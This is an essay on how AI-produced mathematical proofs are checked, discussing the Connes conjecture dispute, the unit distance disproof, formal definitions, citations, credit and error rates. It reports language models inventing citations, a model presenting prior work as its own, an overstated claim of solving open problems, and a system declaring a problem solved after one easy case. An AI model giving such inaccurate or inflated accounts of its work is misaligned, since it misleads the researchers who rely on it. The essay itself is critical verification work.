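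The conjecture concerns groups, which are sets with an operation that can always be undone, such as the integers under addition. Each group has a von Neumann algebra, built by representing the group's elements as (usually infinite) matrices and including all their combinations and limits. This construction can lose information about the group. For example, one group consists of the four pairs of bits, where you add each bit separately without carrying. Another consists of the numbers 0 to 3, where you add and keep the remainder after dividing by 4. These groups differ because any pair of bits added to itself gives zero, while 1 + 1 = 2 in the second group. But their von Neumann algebras are the same, because the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on the number of elements.

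Connes conjectured that no such loss occurs for groups that are ICC and have Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC (has "infinite conjugacy classes") if every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group. Property (T) concerns how a group can act by rotations on a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. If such an action by a group with property (T) moves some vectors of length 1 by as little as you like, it must leave some non-zero vector fixed.

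*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains how OpenAI's counterexample works. The model combined a group H with each of two commutative groups. In one, every element added to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. The von Neumann algebra of each combination depends on a certain probability space and on how H moves its points, but not on how the commutative group adds. The two spaces match, so the algebras do too. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so only one of the combined groups has an element of order four, and the groups are different. Variants of the construction give an infinite family.

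The critic, J. L. Nielsen, traced OpenAI's 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups is not ICC and lacks property (T). *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) reports Nielsen's main objection, that the lemmas establishing ICC concern a transformed version of the group, while the original contains a central element other than the identity. Such an element commutes with everything, so it has only one conjugate, and a group that contains one cannot be ICC. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they passed its checks. Kallel and El Louadi report that an OpenAI mathematician then publicly rebutted the critique, and that others found an apparent error in its group theory and questioned its origin, because the text looked machine-generated and Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website.

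It may seem odd that Lean accepted both sides. But Lean cannot prove that one and the same group both is and is not ICC unless its kernel has a bug, so the two sets of files must describe different objects. Nielsen offers three possible explanations for the mismatch, and they are not equally serious:

- The proof might establish the properties for only part of the group. The kernel rules this out, because the formal theorem includes ICC as an explicit condition on the whole group.
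- The group in the Lean files might not be the one in OpenAI's manuscript. That would be a fault in the manuscript, but any groups with the required properties refute the conjecture.
- The formal definition of property (T) might not match Kazhdan's. No kernel can exclude this, and it would undo the result.

For this reason Kallel and El Louadi seem to me­asure the problem wrongly when they put the dispute down to whether the ICC lemmas apply to the construction. They agree that the release defines ICC in the standard way. Given that definition, whether the lemmas apply is a question of validity, which the kernel answers. (The release specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the summer's kernel repairs, so anyone who relies on the proof should rerun it on a repaired version.)

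Kallel and El Louadi do identify a weakness in the release's definition of property (T). Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the release tests a group only on Hilbert spaces at the group's own level. A definition that tests fewer spaces is easier to satisfy, so a group might pass without having the property. For countable groups like these, a standard argument shows that this cannot happen. Suppose a group fails on some enormous Hilbert space, where it moves some vectors very little but fixes none except zero. For each finite set of group elements and each tolerance 1/n, choose one vector of length 1 that those elements move by less than 1/n. Apply every element of the group to these countably many vectors, and take the smallest closed subspace that contains the results. The group fails on this subspace too, and the subspace is small enough to have a copy at every level,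 including the one the release tests.

The conjecture is false even if OpenAI's groups are set aside, because Zhou had drafted a different counterexample by 27 July 2026, a few days before the announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of it under Zhou's guidance, Lean checked selected parts, and Zhou checked the whole. The counterexample keeps both ingredient groups the same and changes only how one acts on the other. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which covers the reviews available on 27 August, lists one assessment of OpenAI's construction, a favourable one. It notes that Zhou's result confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also records the conjecture as disproved. On 13 September theHigherGeometer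 (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, was still passing on Nielsen's abstract, which ends with the claim that the conjecture remains open. Nielsen's objections do not apply to Zhou's groups. A narrower version of the conjecture remains open for higher-rank lattices, the highly symmetric groups that had inspired Connes.

Critics can also misread a statement. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how they helped to write a mistaken objection to another of the ten results, on quantum games. The manuscript put a bar over a symbol to mean that a player's round fails. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the meaning from failure to success. The reviewers found a real error, but it was in the altered formula and not in the one OpenAI wrote. They withdrew the objection once they looked at the typeset page.

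### How much there is to read

A reader who wants to know what OpenAI proved needs only the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files from the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement of the Connes result is 223 lines long.

But those lines are slow to read, because the statements rarely use Mathlib's definitions of the central notions. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorems and 218 definitions written for this release. The file on spherical codes has 60 of these definitions. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters for cryptography, has 40, including definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The Connes file has 22, including ICC, property (T) and the von Neumann algebra itself. Two of the results need only three each. A reader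 must compare every definition with the standard one, and for the Connes file that takes someone who knows both von Neumann algebras and Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own metadata gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the reviewing.

Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis required much less new reading, even though the proof was hundreds of times longer. Mathlib already contained the statement. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the exception for s = 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. Mathlib's contributors wrote the definition and the statement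 before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit one, and other people had since proved theorems about the same zeta function.

### Fetzer's argument

Somebody still had to decide that Mathlib's zeta function is the one Riemann studied. An old argument implies that no software can ever take over this last step. The philosopher James Fetzer made it in 1988 about computer programs. A proof can show that a program's text meets a specification, he argued, but not that a physical machine will behave accordingly, because the machine is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi's claim that machines can check only validity rests on the same reasoning, applied to mathematics:

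1. A mechanical check can only compare one formal object with another.
2. The question that mathematicians asked is not a formal object. They pass it on through papers, seminars, examples and habits of use.
3. To check a formal statement against the question mechanically, someone must therefore first write a formal version of the question.
4. Whether this new version matches the question is just as doubtful as whether the original statement did.
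5. So either people go on writing formal versions for ever, or at some point a person judges, without mechanical help, that a formal statement means what the question meant.

If a "mechanical check" means a derivation by fixed rules, the premise that machines compare only formal objects is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument is easier to challenge.

### Shared definitions

A question can itself be a formal object. Once a field has adopted a formal definition, people can use it to state their questions directly. For example, a mathematician who sets out to prove Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis has a formal question from the start. Problems on the AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website are posed this way. They should need little beyond Mathlib's existing definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup", and people review each new problem before it joins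 the benchmark.

This still depends on human judgement, because people had to compare Mathlib's definitions with the textbooks. But they did so once, and every later theorem that uses those definitions can rely on that check. The reply fails where Mathlib lacks the definitions needed. Buzzard remarked in December 2025 that it is highly nontrivial even to state that certain standard spaces in geometry exist, and that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions. Von Neumann algebras of groups are a similar case, as the 22 definitions in the Connes file show.

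### Independent formalizations and known consequences

Suppose two teams formalize a notion separately, and a computer then confirms that their definitions are equivalent. If each team goes wrong one time in 20, and their errors are independent, both go wrong one time in 400. An error that only one team makes will block the proof of equivalence. When the proof succeeds, the chance that both definitions are wrong is below 0.3%, compared with 5% for one team alone. This contradicts Fetzer's premise that a second formal version leaves us where we began, because the agreement is evidence for both versions even though neither is certain.

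When two teams formalize the same result, they have to compare their definitions, not their finished theorems. In logic any two true statements are equivalent, so once both theorems are proved, their equivalence is automatic and doesn't show that they say the same thing. Showing that two versions of property (T) hold for exactly the same groups would be informative. The teams must also work from different sources. Everyone who formalized Erdős problem 75 from the 1995 paper would have left out the same condition, so their versions would have agreed.

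Another way to test a formal statement is to derive known results from it, as Andrew Sutherland did for the Riemann hypothesis with some of its consequences and equivalent forms. Some formal versions are much easier to read than others, so they are not all equally doubtful. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/log t, taken from 2 to x, by at most a constant times √x log x. A reader can understand this claim with primes, logarithms and integrals but no complex numbers. If someone derives it in Lean from the formal hypothesis, any proof of that hypothesis will also prove the claim about primes, even if Mathlib's zeta function has a defect that nobody has noticed.

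The same method works for single definitions. In the Jacobian case, Ramos and colleagues showed that their formal derivative agrees with the ordinary one. For property (T), one could prove that OpenAI's definition holds for the group of 3 × 3 whole-number matrices with determinant 1, which has the property, and fails for the whole numbers under addition, which lack it. A definition that every group satisfied would fail the second test.

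A formal theorem that is stronger than the question still settles it, so an error does harm only if it makes the statement too weak. In a counterexample, this happens when the required properties are too easy to satisfy. OpenAI's definition of property (T) tested fewer spaces, which mattered because it could make the property easier to satisfy. A definition can pass any number of tests and still be wrong on a case nobody tried. Only a proof that it is equivalent to an accepted definition rules this out, and someone must still have read the accepted definition.

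### AI systems as readers

Fetzer's argument concludes that a person must make the final judgement, but its premises show only that this judgement is not a derivation by fixed rules. A language model that reads a conjecture in a paper and some Lean code, then gives an opinion on whether they match, is not carrying out such a derivation either. So this reply disputes the unstated premise that only people can judge what a formal statement means, without disputing any of the numbered ones.

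Kallel and El Louadi point out that developers score AI translators on informal statements that people have paired with formal ones. A good score therefore reflects past human judgements and cannot certify a match for a question that nobody has yet paired with a formal statement. The same limit applies to people. We trust a specialist's reading of a new statement because he or she read earlier ones well, and an AI system can build up the same kind of record.

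The more practical difficulty is that the checks may not be independent. In OpenAI's release, a model wrote the formal statements and AI agents reviewed them, so a misunderstanding common to such systems could pass through both stages. During the Connes dispute, some participants asked language models which side was right, which has the same drawback. It would be safer if a reader from a different developer saw only the formal file and wrote out its meaning in plain language, and a specialist then compared that text with the conjecture.

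When Barreto posted his first proof of problem 728, the problem's wording was compatible with more than one question. Even an excellent reader could not have determined which one was meant, because nobody had settled it. An AI system could have listed the possible readings and argued for the best one, but the forum had to agree on a reading before the problem had a definite meaning.

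## Which earlier results a discovery depends on

A research paper typically proves a few new statements and relies on dozens of others from textbooks and earlier papers. Someone who checks every line of the paper has therefore checked only part of the argument, even if the theorem states exactly what researchers wanted to know.

### The graph of prerequisites

The dependencies between results can be drawn as a graph, where each result is a point with an arrow to every earlier result, definition or assumption that its proof uses. These prerequisites have their own prerequisites, and the arrows eventually lead to the axioms. The arrows must never form a loop, because a result would then be part of its own proof. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built such graphs while formalizing two papers on Erdős problems. The agents proved 258 lemmas and theorems, each only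 after everything it used had been proved.

A proof can be in one of three conditions:

- **Complete.** Someone has checked every path down to the axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a proof of this kind in Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote it in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.
- **Conditional.** The reasoning is correct, but it takes some results on trust. Such a proof establishes that the theorem is true if those results are. Most printed mathematics is conditional in this sense.
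- **Broken.** The proof cites a statement that is false, or that appears nowhere in the literature, so it doesn't support its conclusion.

In Lean, an author can assume a borrowed result as an axiom or as a hypothesis of the theorem. The command that lists a theorem's axioms doesn't list its hypotheses, so a reader also has to check the theorem's statement for those.

Small doubts about borrowed results add up. Suppose a proof cites 30 results, each with a 1% chance of failing, either because it is false or because it doesn't cover the case it is applied to. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 results hold is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%. Without independence, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do.

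But this is the chance that the proof has a false prerequisite, not that the theorem is false. Someone might argue that 7 is prime because all odd numbers are prime. The premise is false, but 7 is still prime. In research, a proof often needs only a weak consequence of the result it cites, and that consequence may be true even if the full result isn't. The theorem may also have another proof. If two proofs share no citations and each has a 26% chance of citing a false result, the chance that both do is about 7%.

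Errors in recent AI papers have often been fixable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI checker OSVerify reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on planar unit distances, and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes.

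### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's best-known result of May 2026 relies heavily on earlier work. It concerns how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In a large square grid, most points have four nearest neighbours, which makes about 2n pairs.

In 1946, Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Two grid points whose coordinates differ by a and b are √(a² + b²) apart. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. If the grid is shrunk so that this distance becomes 1, it has nearly 8n unit distances. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and the best choice for each n gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows.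 Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement of n points also approaches 1.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that the exponent can't exceed 4/3 by any fixed amount.

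This conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement can refute it. OpenAI needed an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that the family exists. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, by contrast, is a short object that anyone can test with arithmetic.

### The number theory behind the disproof

Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced them with integers from larger number fields, systems formed by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. These integers form a lattice with more than the two dimensions of the Gaussian integers. In suitable fields, many of the lattice's steps have length 1 when projected onto the plane, so projecting a bounded piece of the lattice gives a set of points with a great many unit distances.

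The method needs an infinite sequence of fields of growing dimension whose lattices don't become too sparse. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that such sequences exist. The proof relies on class field theory for this, which describes certain extensions of a number field, and in particular on two theorems about groups. A group can be described by d generators, from which all its elements can be built, and r relations, which are equations between the generators.

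- Igor Shafarevich showed in 1963 that for the symmetry groups of certain sequences of fields, r is at most d plus a constant.
- Evgeny Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that a finite group of the relevant kind must have r greater than d²/4.

If d is large enough, a finite group can't satisfy both bounds, so the group must be infinite and the sequence of fields never ends. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a small example in its simplified version of the proof. The example uses fields built from the six primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, for which d is 5 and r is at most 6. A finite group would need more than 25/4 = 6.25 relations, so this group is infinite.

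The disproof would still work if the Golod–Shafarevich inequality were weaker, even though the margin here is only 0.25. If Golod and Shafarevich had made a mistake and the correct bound were only d²/8, six primes would no longer be enough, because 25/8 is about 3.1. But with ten suitable primes, d would be 9 and r at most 10, which is less than 81/8, or 10.125. The group would again be infinite, and the disproof would hold with a smaller δ.

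The proof depends even less on the exact form of another earlier result, a bound on a field's class number, which measures how far unique factorization into primes fails. Alon and colleagues found a convenient reference for this bound with ChatGPT's help. They note that several standard arguments give bounds of the same general form, so they could replace the citation if it were wrong.

One version of the conjecture can be refuted without class field theory. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison attributes to Erdős's 1946 paper the more specific claim that a single constant C gives the upper bound n^(1 + C/log log n) for all large n. Alpöge used only elementary results to write a one-page argument that no such constant exists. According to Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean version of this argument depends only on Lean's three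 standard axioms. If the Golod–Shafarevich theorem were false, the specific claim would still be false, but the stronger result with a fixed δ would lose its known proof.

### From thirty assumptions to none

In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard describes how people and AI systems removed the assumptions from a formalization of OpenAI's disproof. When OpenAI announced the disproof, his first question was whether anyone had formalized it, and nobody had. On 26 May, Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist and chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence, emailed him to say that the company's AI system had formalized the entire paper. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning found that the system had proved only a conditional theorem: if the deep number theory is correct, the counterexample exists.

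Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a proof with 33,087 lines of Lean. The proof's developers began with about 30 assumed theorems and reduced them to two, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on relations. If each assumed theorem had an independent 1% chance of being false, this would cut the chance that at least one is false from 26% to 2%.

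Assumed theorems need careful reading because Lean can't check whether they are true. Buzzard found errors in how the first version stated them, and the system corrected these in a second run. Even one missing word can make such a statement false. For example, the inequality d² < 4r applies to every nontrivial finite group of the relevant kind. Without "nontrivial", the statement would also cover the group with only one element, for which d and r are both zero. It would then imply 0 < 0, a contradiction from which anyone could prove any theorem.

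The two remaining assumptions looked much harder to remove. Buzzard estimates that the number theory behind them takes more than 100 pages to prove, because it needs large parts of global class field theory. When he helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, formalizing the global part still seemed a fantasy. A year later, the easier, local part was nearly finished.

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's new model, Sol, to a proof from the axioms alone. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about 36 times as many as the conditional proof. People took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.3 million lines. Buzzard ran Sol's code in isolation, in case it was malicious, and found that it did contain hard theorems of global class field theory. The public repository *Erdos90* has the model's original proof and the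 version submitted to Lean's leaderboard.

### False and invented citations

Logical Intelligence borrowed real theorems, but language models also invent them. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 regularly did this when asked for research-level proofs. Without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations had errors. Some theorems were made up, some were credited to the wrong people, some web addresses led nowhere, and some real sources did not contain the claimed statement. A proof with such a citation can still read well because the steps around it are correct.

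Each fault needs a different check:

| Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Search for it in libraries and databases |
| The source exists but lacks the statement | Compare the citation with the text |
| The statement has conditions that the proof ignores | Compare those conditions with the case in the proof |
| The published statement is false | Prove it again, or find a counterexample |

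QED, the system that An and colleagues built in response, has separate AI agents write and check each proof. The checking agents are given the problem and the finished proof, but none of the reasoning that led to it. They compare each citation with the exact statement in its source, then check the argument step by step. Of 214 candidate proofs that QED wrote with GPT-5.5, its checkers accepted 17, and specialists confirmed all 17. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if one in six accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 17 would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

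Matching the text can't reveal an error in the source. Buzzard ran into this when he had Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition of a classical theory in algebra. He read it through without noticing that one claim about a standard construction was false. He then gave it to the developers of Logos, a tool he wanted to try for formalizing the theory, and they returned an explicit counterexample to the claim. Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the argument wrong rather than merely failing to formalize it.

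Formalization also rules out invented citations. If a Lean proof refers to a theorem that isn't in the library, Lean reports an error. The author must then prove the theorem or openly assume it.

### What to recheck first

With complete proofs like those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the unit distance result, nobody has to choose which prerequisites to trust. But Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas. Where a complete proof would take too much work, people have to decide which prerequisites are worth their time to check.

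Anyone checking a discovery should first consider how much of it depends on each earlier result. Zhang and colleagues use the term "repair radius" for the number of statements that must change if one of them turns out to be wrong, and their agents try to arrange each proof to keep this number small. Checkers should also consider whether another result could replace the earlier one. The whole unit distance proof depends on the class number bound, but an error in that bound would do little damage because other bounds could replace it.

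A long record of use is evidence for a result, provided that a mistake would have shown up. Suppose a lemma has a 5% chance of being false, and each independent use would expose a false lemma 10% of the time. After 20 uses without trouble, the chance that it is false falls to

(0.05 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. Twenty papers that merely repeat the citation provide no such evidence. The theorems of Golod and Shafarevich have a strong record. Alon and colleagues point out that mathematicians have used the infinite sequences of fields they provide for decades, for example to construct codes and dense packings of spheres.

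This record counts for much less if a proof uses the result outside its original conditions. Shafarevich's bound on relations, as Logical Intelligence states it, holds for odd primes p, and the model's proof uses p = 3. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues uses p = 2, which that statement doesn't cover, so they cite theorems in a textbook by Helmut Koch that do. Combining their argument with Logical Intelligence's statement would leave a gap in the proof, even though each is correct on its own.

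Given these considerations, someone checking the unit distance proof would start with the two new lemmas that connect number fields with sets of points, because the whole proof depends on them and nobody had used them before. The exact form of Shafarevich's bound would come next, because a reader could easily apply it to the wrong prime. The checker could leave the class number bound until later.

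### Whether a result is new

A claim that an AI system has solved an open problem is also a claim that nobody had solved it before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom's website listed the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

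The solutions in this episode were real, and OpenAI's mistake was about whether they were new. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* instead describes it as a maths error that Bloom caught. Finding the solutions was still useful, because it saved others from working on problems that somebody had already solved. Seven months later Bloom co-wrote the companion paper on unit distances, and he had no doubt that this time the model had solved an open problem.

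Novelty is harder to establish than correctness because a single earlier paper can refute it, and no search can rule out that such a paper exists. The best evidence is a thorough search by people who know the field and the different names the result might have appeared under. The DeepMind team behind Aletheia learned from such a search that most of the system's correct answers were already in the literature.

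A formal proof doesn't show whether an AI system proved a result or merely retrieved it, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does. Lean accepts a copied argument as readily as an original one. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) rightly treat originality as a separate question that needs its own search. They note that First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, assesses attribution separately from correctness.

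The main ideas behind a new theorem can also come from earlier work. Alon and colleagues trace crucial parts of the unit distance proof to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and to Golod and Shafarevich. Melanie Matchett Wood, who co-wrote the companion paper, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature. She said this would be professional malpractice in a human author who knew that work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation about a later OpenAI paper on packing spheres in very high dimensions. He told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own.

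### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

The question of credit came up again on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. The proof shows that the theory without matter particles is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory has no massless particles, is still open.

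OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the result, and they accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page manuscript.

OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. Witten thinks mathematicians would have finished it by the 1990s if there had been ten Balabans. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) gives the committee's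 view that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

A proof can therefore draw on earlier work without logically depending on it. A Lean proof that includes proofs of everything it needs depends only on the axioms, no matter how much it draws on Balaban's work. A Lean file also doesn't need a bibliography. The committee at first released the Lean code but kept the manuscript private, which made it harder for outsiders to see what the argument had taken from earlier work. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post hosted by Columbia University, reports that the committee published the manuscript later, after much controversy.

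The same critic had objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The critic thinks OpenAI proved only this weak form, but the committee judged that the formal theorem matched the existence half of the problem. They disagree about whether the theorem matches the official problem, so neither the kernel's check of the proof nor a better list of references can resolve the dispute.

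## Where long derivations go wrong

AI systems still write many of their proofs in ordinary prose, where an invalid step can go unnoticed, and a longer proof has more steps that could fail. Suppose that a proof has n steps, that each is wrong with probability e independently of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the proof. The whole proof is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

A system that gets 99.9% of its steps right would therefore complete a 1,000-step proof correctly only about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length at which the chance of success falls to a given level. It falls to one half at 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, 693 with 99.9% and about 6,900 with 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the system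 attempt proofs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

### What the formula leaves out

Errors are rarely independent, and errors that cluster in a few proofs ruin fewer proofs than the same number spread evenly. Suppose a system writes 1,000-step proofs. In one proof out of ten, it misunderstands a key definition and gets 1% of the steps wrong, and in the other nine it makes no mistakes. On average it gets one step in 1,000 wrong, yet 90% of its proofs are right. If every step had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, only 37% would be right.

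Many errors are also harmless, because a small repair fixes the argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. If 3 errors in 17 are fatal, the chance of completing 1,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy without a fatal error is 84%, compared with 37% if every error is fatal. The 84% is probably too optimistic, since four days is a short time to find the worst mistakes. A system can also catch errors before it finishes. If it repairs nine in ten, its chance of success over 1,000 steps rises to 90% even if every remaining error is fatal.

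These assumptions make a great difference in practice. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of the graceful tree conjecture for all trees with at most seven leaves. A tree is a connected network without loops. According to the conjecture, you can number the points of any tree with m edges from 0 to m so that the differences along the edges are exactly 1, 2, …, m. The proof rests on 1,587 separate facts, which an AI verifier accepted but no person has checked. If each fact has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and any wrong fact is fatal, the proof has a 20% chance of being right. If only one error in ten is fatal, the chance is 85%.

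Nobody knows the true error rate for those facts. On other problems, a fresh AI verifier rechecked 206 facts that the same software had accepted after its own review, and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the second verifier may also have made mistakes.

### When one error leads to another

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues measured this effect with a task that requires little planning or knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

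Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is far higher than the first-turn error rate, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation grew long, or because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. When the history was entirely correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate turn 100 became. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has begun, so mistakes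 in the text apparently make further mistakes more likely. Larger models were just as prone to this.

Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without such reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. An even chance of getting 2,100 steps right requires an accuracy of about 99.97% per step. These are 2025 models, and later ones are much stronger. But keeping a running total tests only whether a model can carry out a plan it has been given. Writing a proof also requires finding the plan, and some steps in a proof are much harder than others.

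Errors can also spread through what a system stores for later use. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, ran a team of AI agents on an open problem about error-correcting codes. The agents saved useful lemmas in a shared library, taking them from attempted proofs and from the reviews that rejected those proofs. Of the 93 saved lemmas, 24 came from the reviews. One reads, in part, "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". A reviewer had written this to point out an arithmetic error in a proof, but in the library it looked like an established fact about the problem. Of the 1,469 answers that agents later got from the library, 174 cited at least one lemma of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this damaged the later proofs.

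### Kinds of error

The formula treats all steps alike, but proofs tend to fail in a few recognisable ways. Many of the clearest examples come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved themselves but whose solutions they have not yet published.

A recurring complaint is that the proof has a gap at the hardest step. One First Proof problem was to determine whether a certain symmetry of a matroid, an abstract model of independence, extends to a larger structure built from it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a clear solution that covered the easy material at length but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph, which appealed to well-known but irrelevant books and to standard arguments that don't suffice.

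A proof can also go wrong by using a lemma in a stronger form than the one proved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemma 4.2 states that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. Lemma 5.1 then uses this as though all the non-zero elements of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The mistake is easy to miss if you remember Lemma 4.2 only roughly. Barkallah and colleagues exposed it by having a language model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises written out, and check each block by itself.

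The same thing can happen to a borrowed result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a First Proof problem on random processes cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total probability zero, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions.

A proof with a missed case is sound for the cases it covers but leaves out others. For example, dividing both sides of x² = x by x gives x = 1 and loses the solution x = 0. On a First Proof problem about lattices, the Princeton system Momus split the proof into cases, solved an easy one and then used an unjustified claim to declare the whole problem solved. The cases a proof needs depend on the statement being proved. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge faulted proofs of two of Euclid's propositions for leaving out cube numbers, which the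 classicist Thomas Heath's proof discusses. The proofs didn't need to cover cubes, because the propositions concern only squares.

An argument is circular if one of its premises already assumes the conclusion. Richard Schwartz showed in 2025 that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz posed a variant in which the band consists of flat triangles whose edges may stretch or shrink. Momus applied the published theorem directly, but the theorem doesn't cover bands that stretch, and assuming that it does essentially assumes the answer. Circularity may be harder to see in a long proof, for instance when Lemma 3 uses Lemma 7 and Lemma 7 uses Lemma 3 forty pages later.

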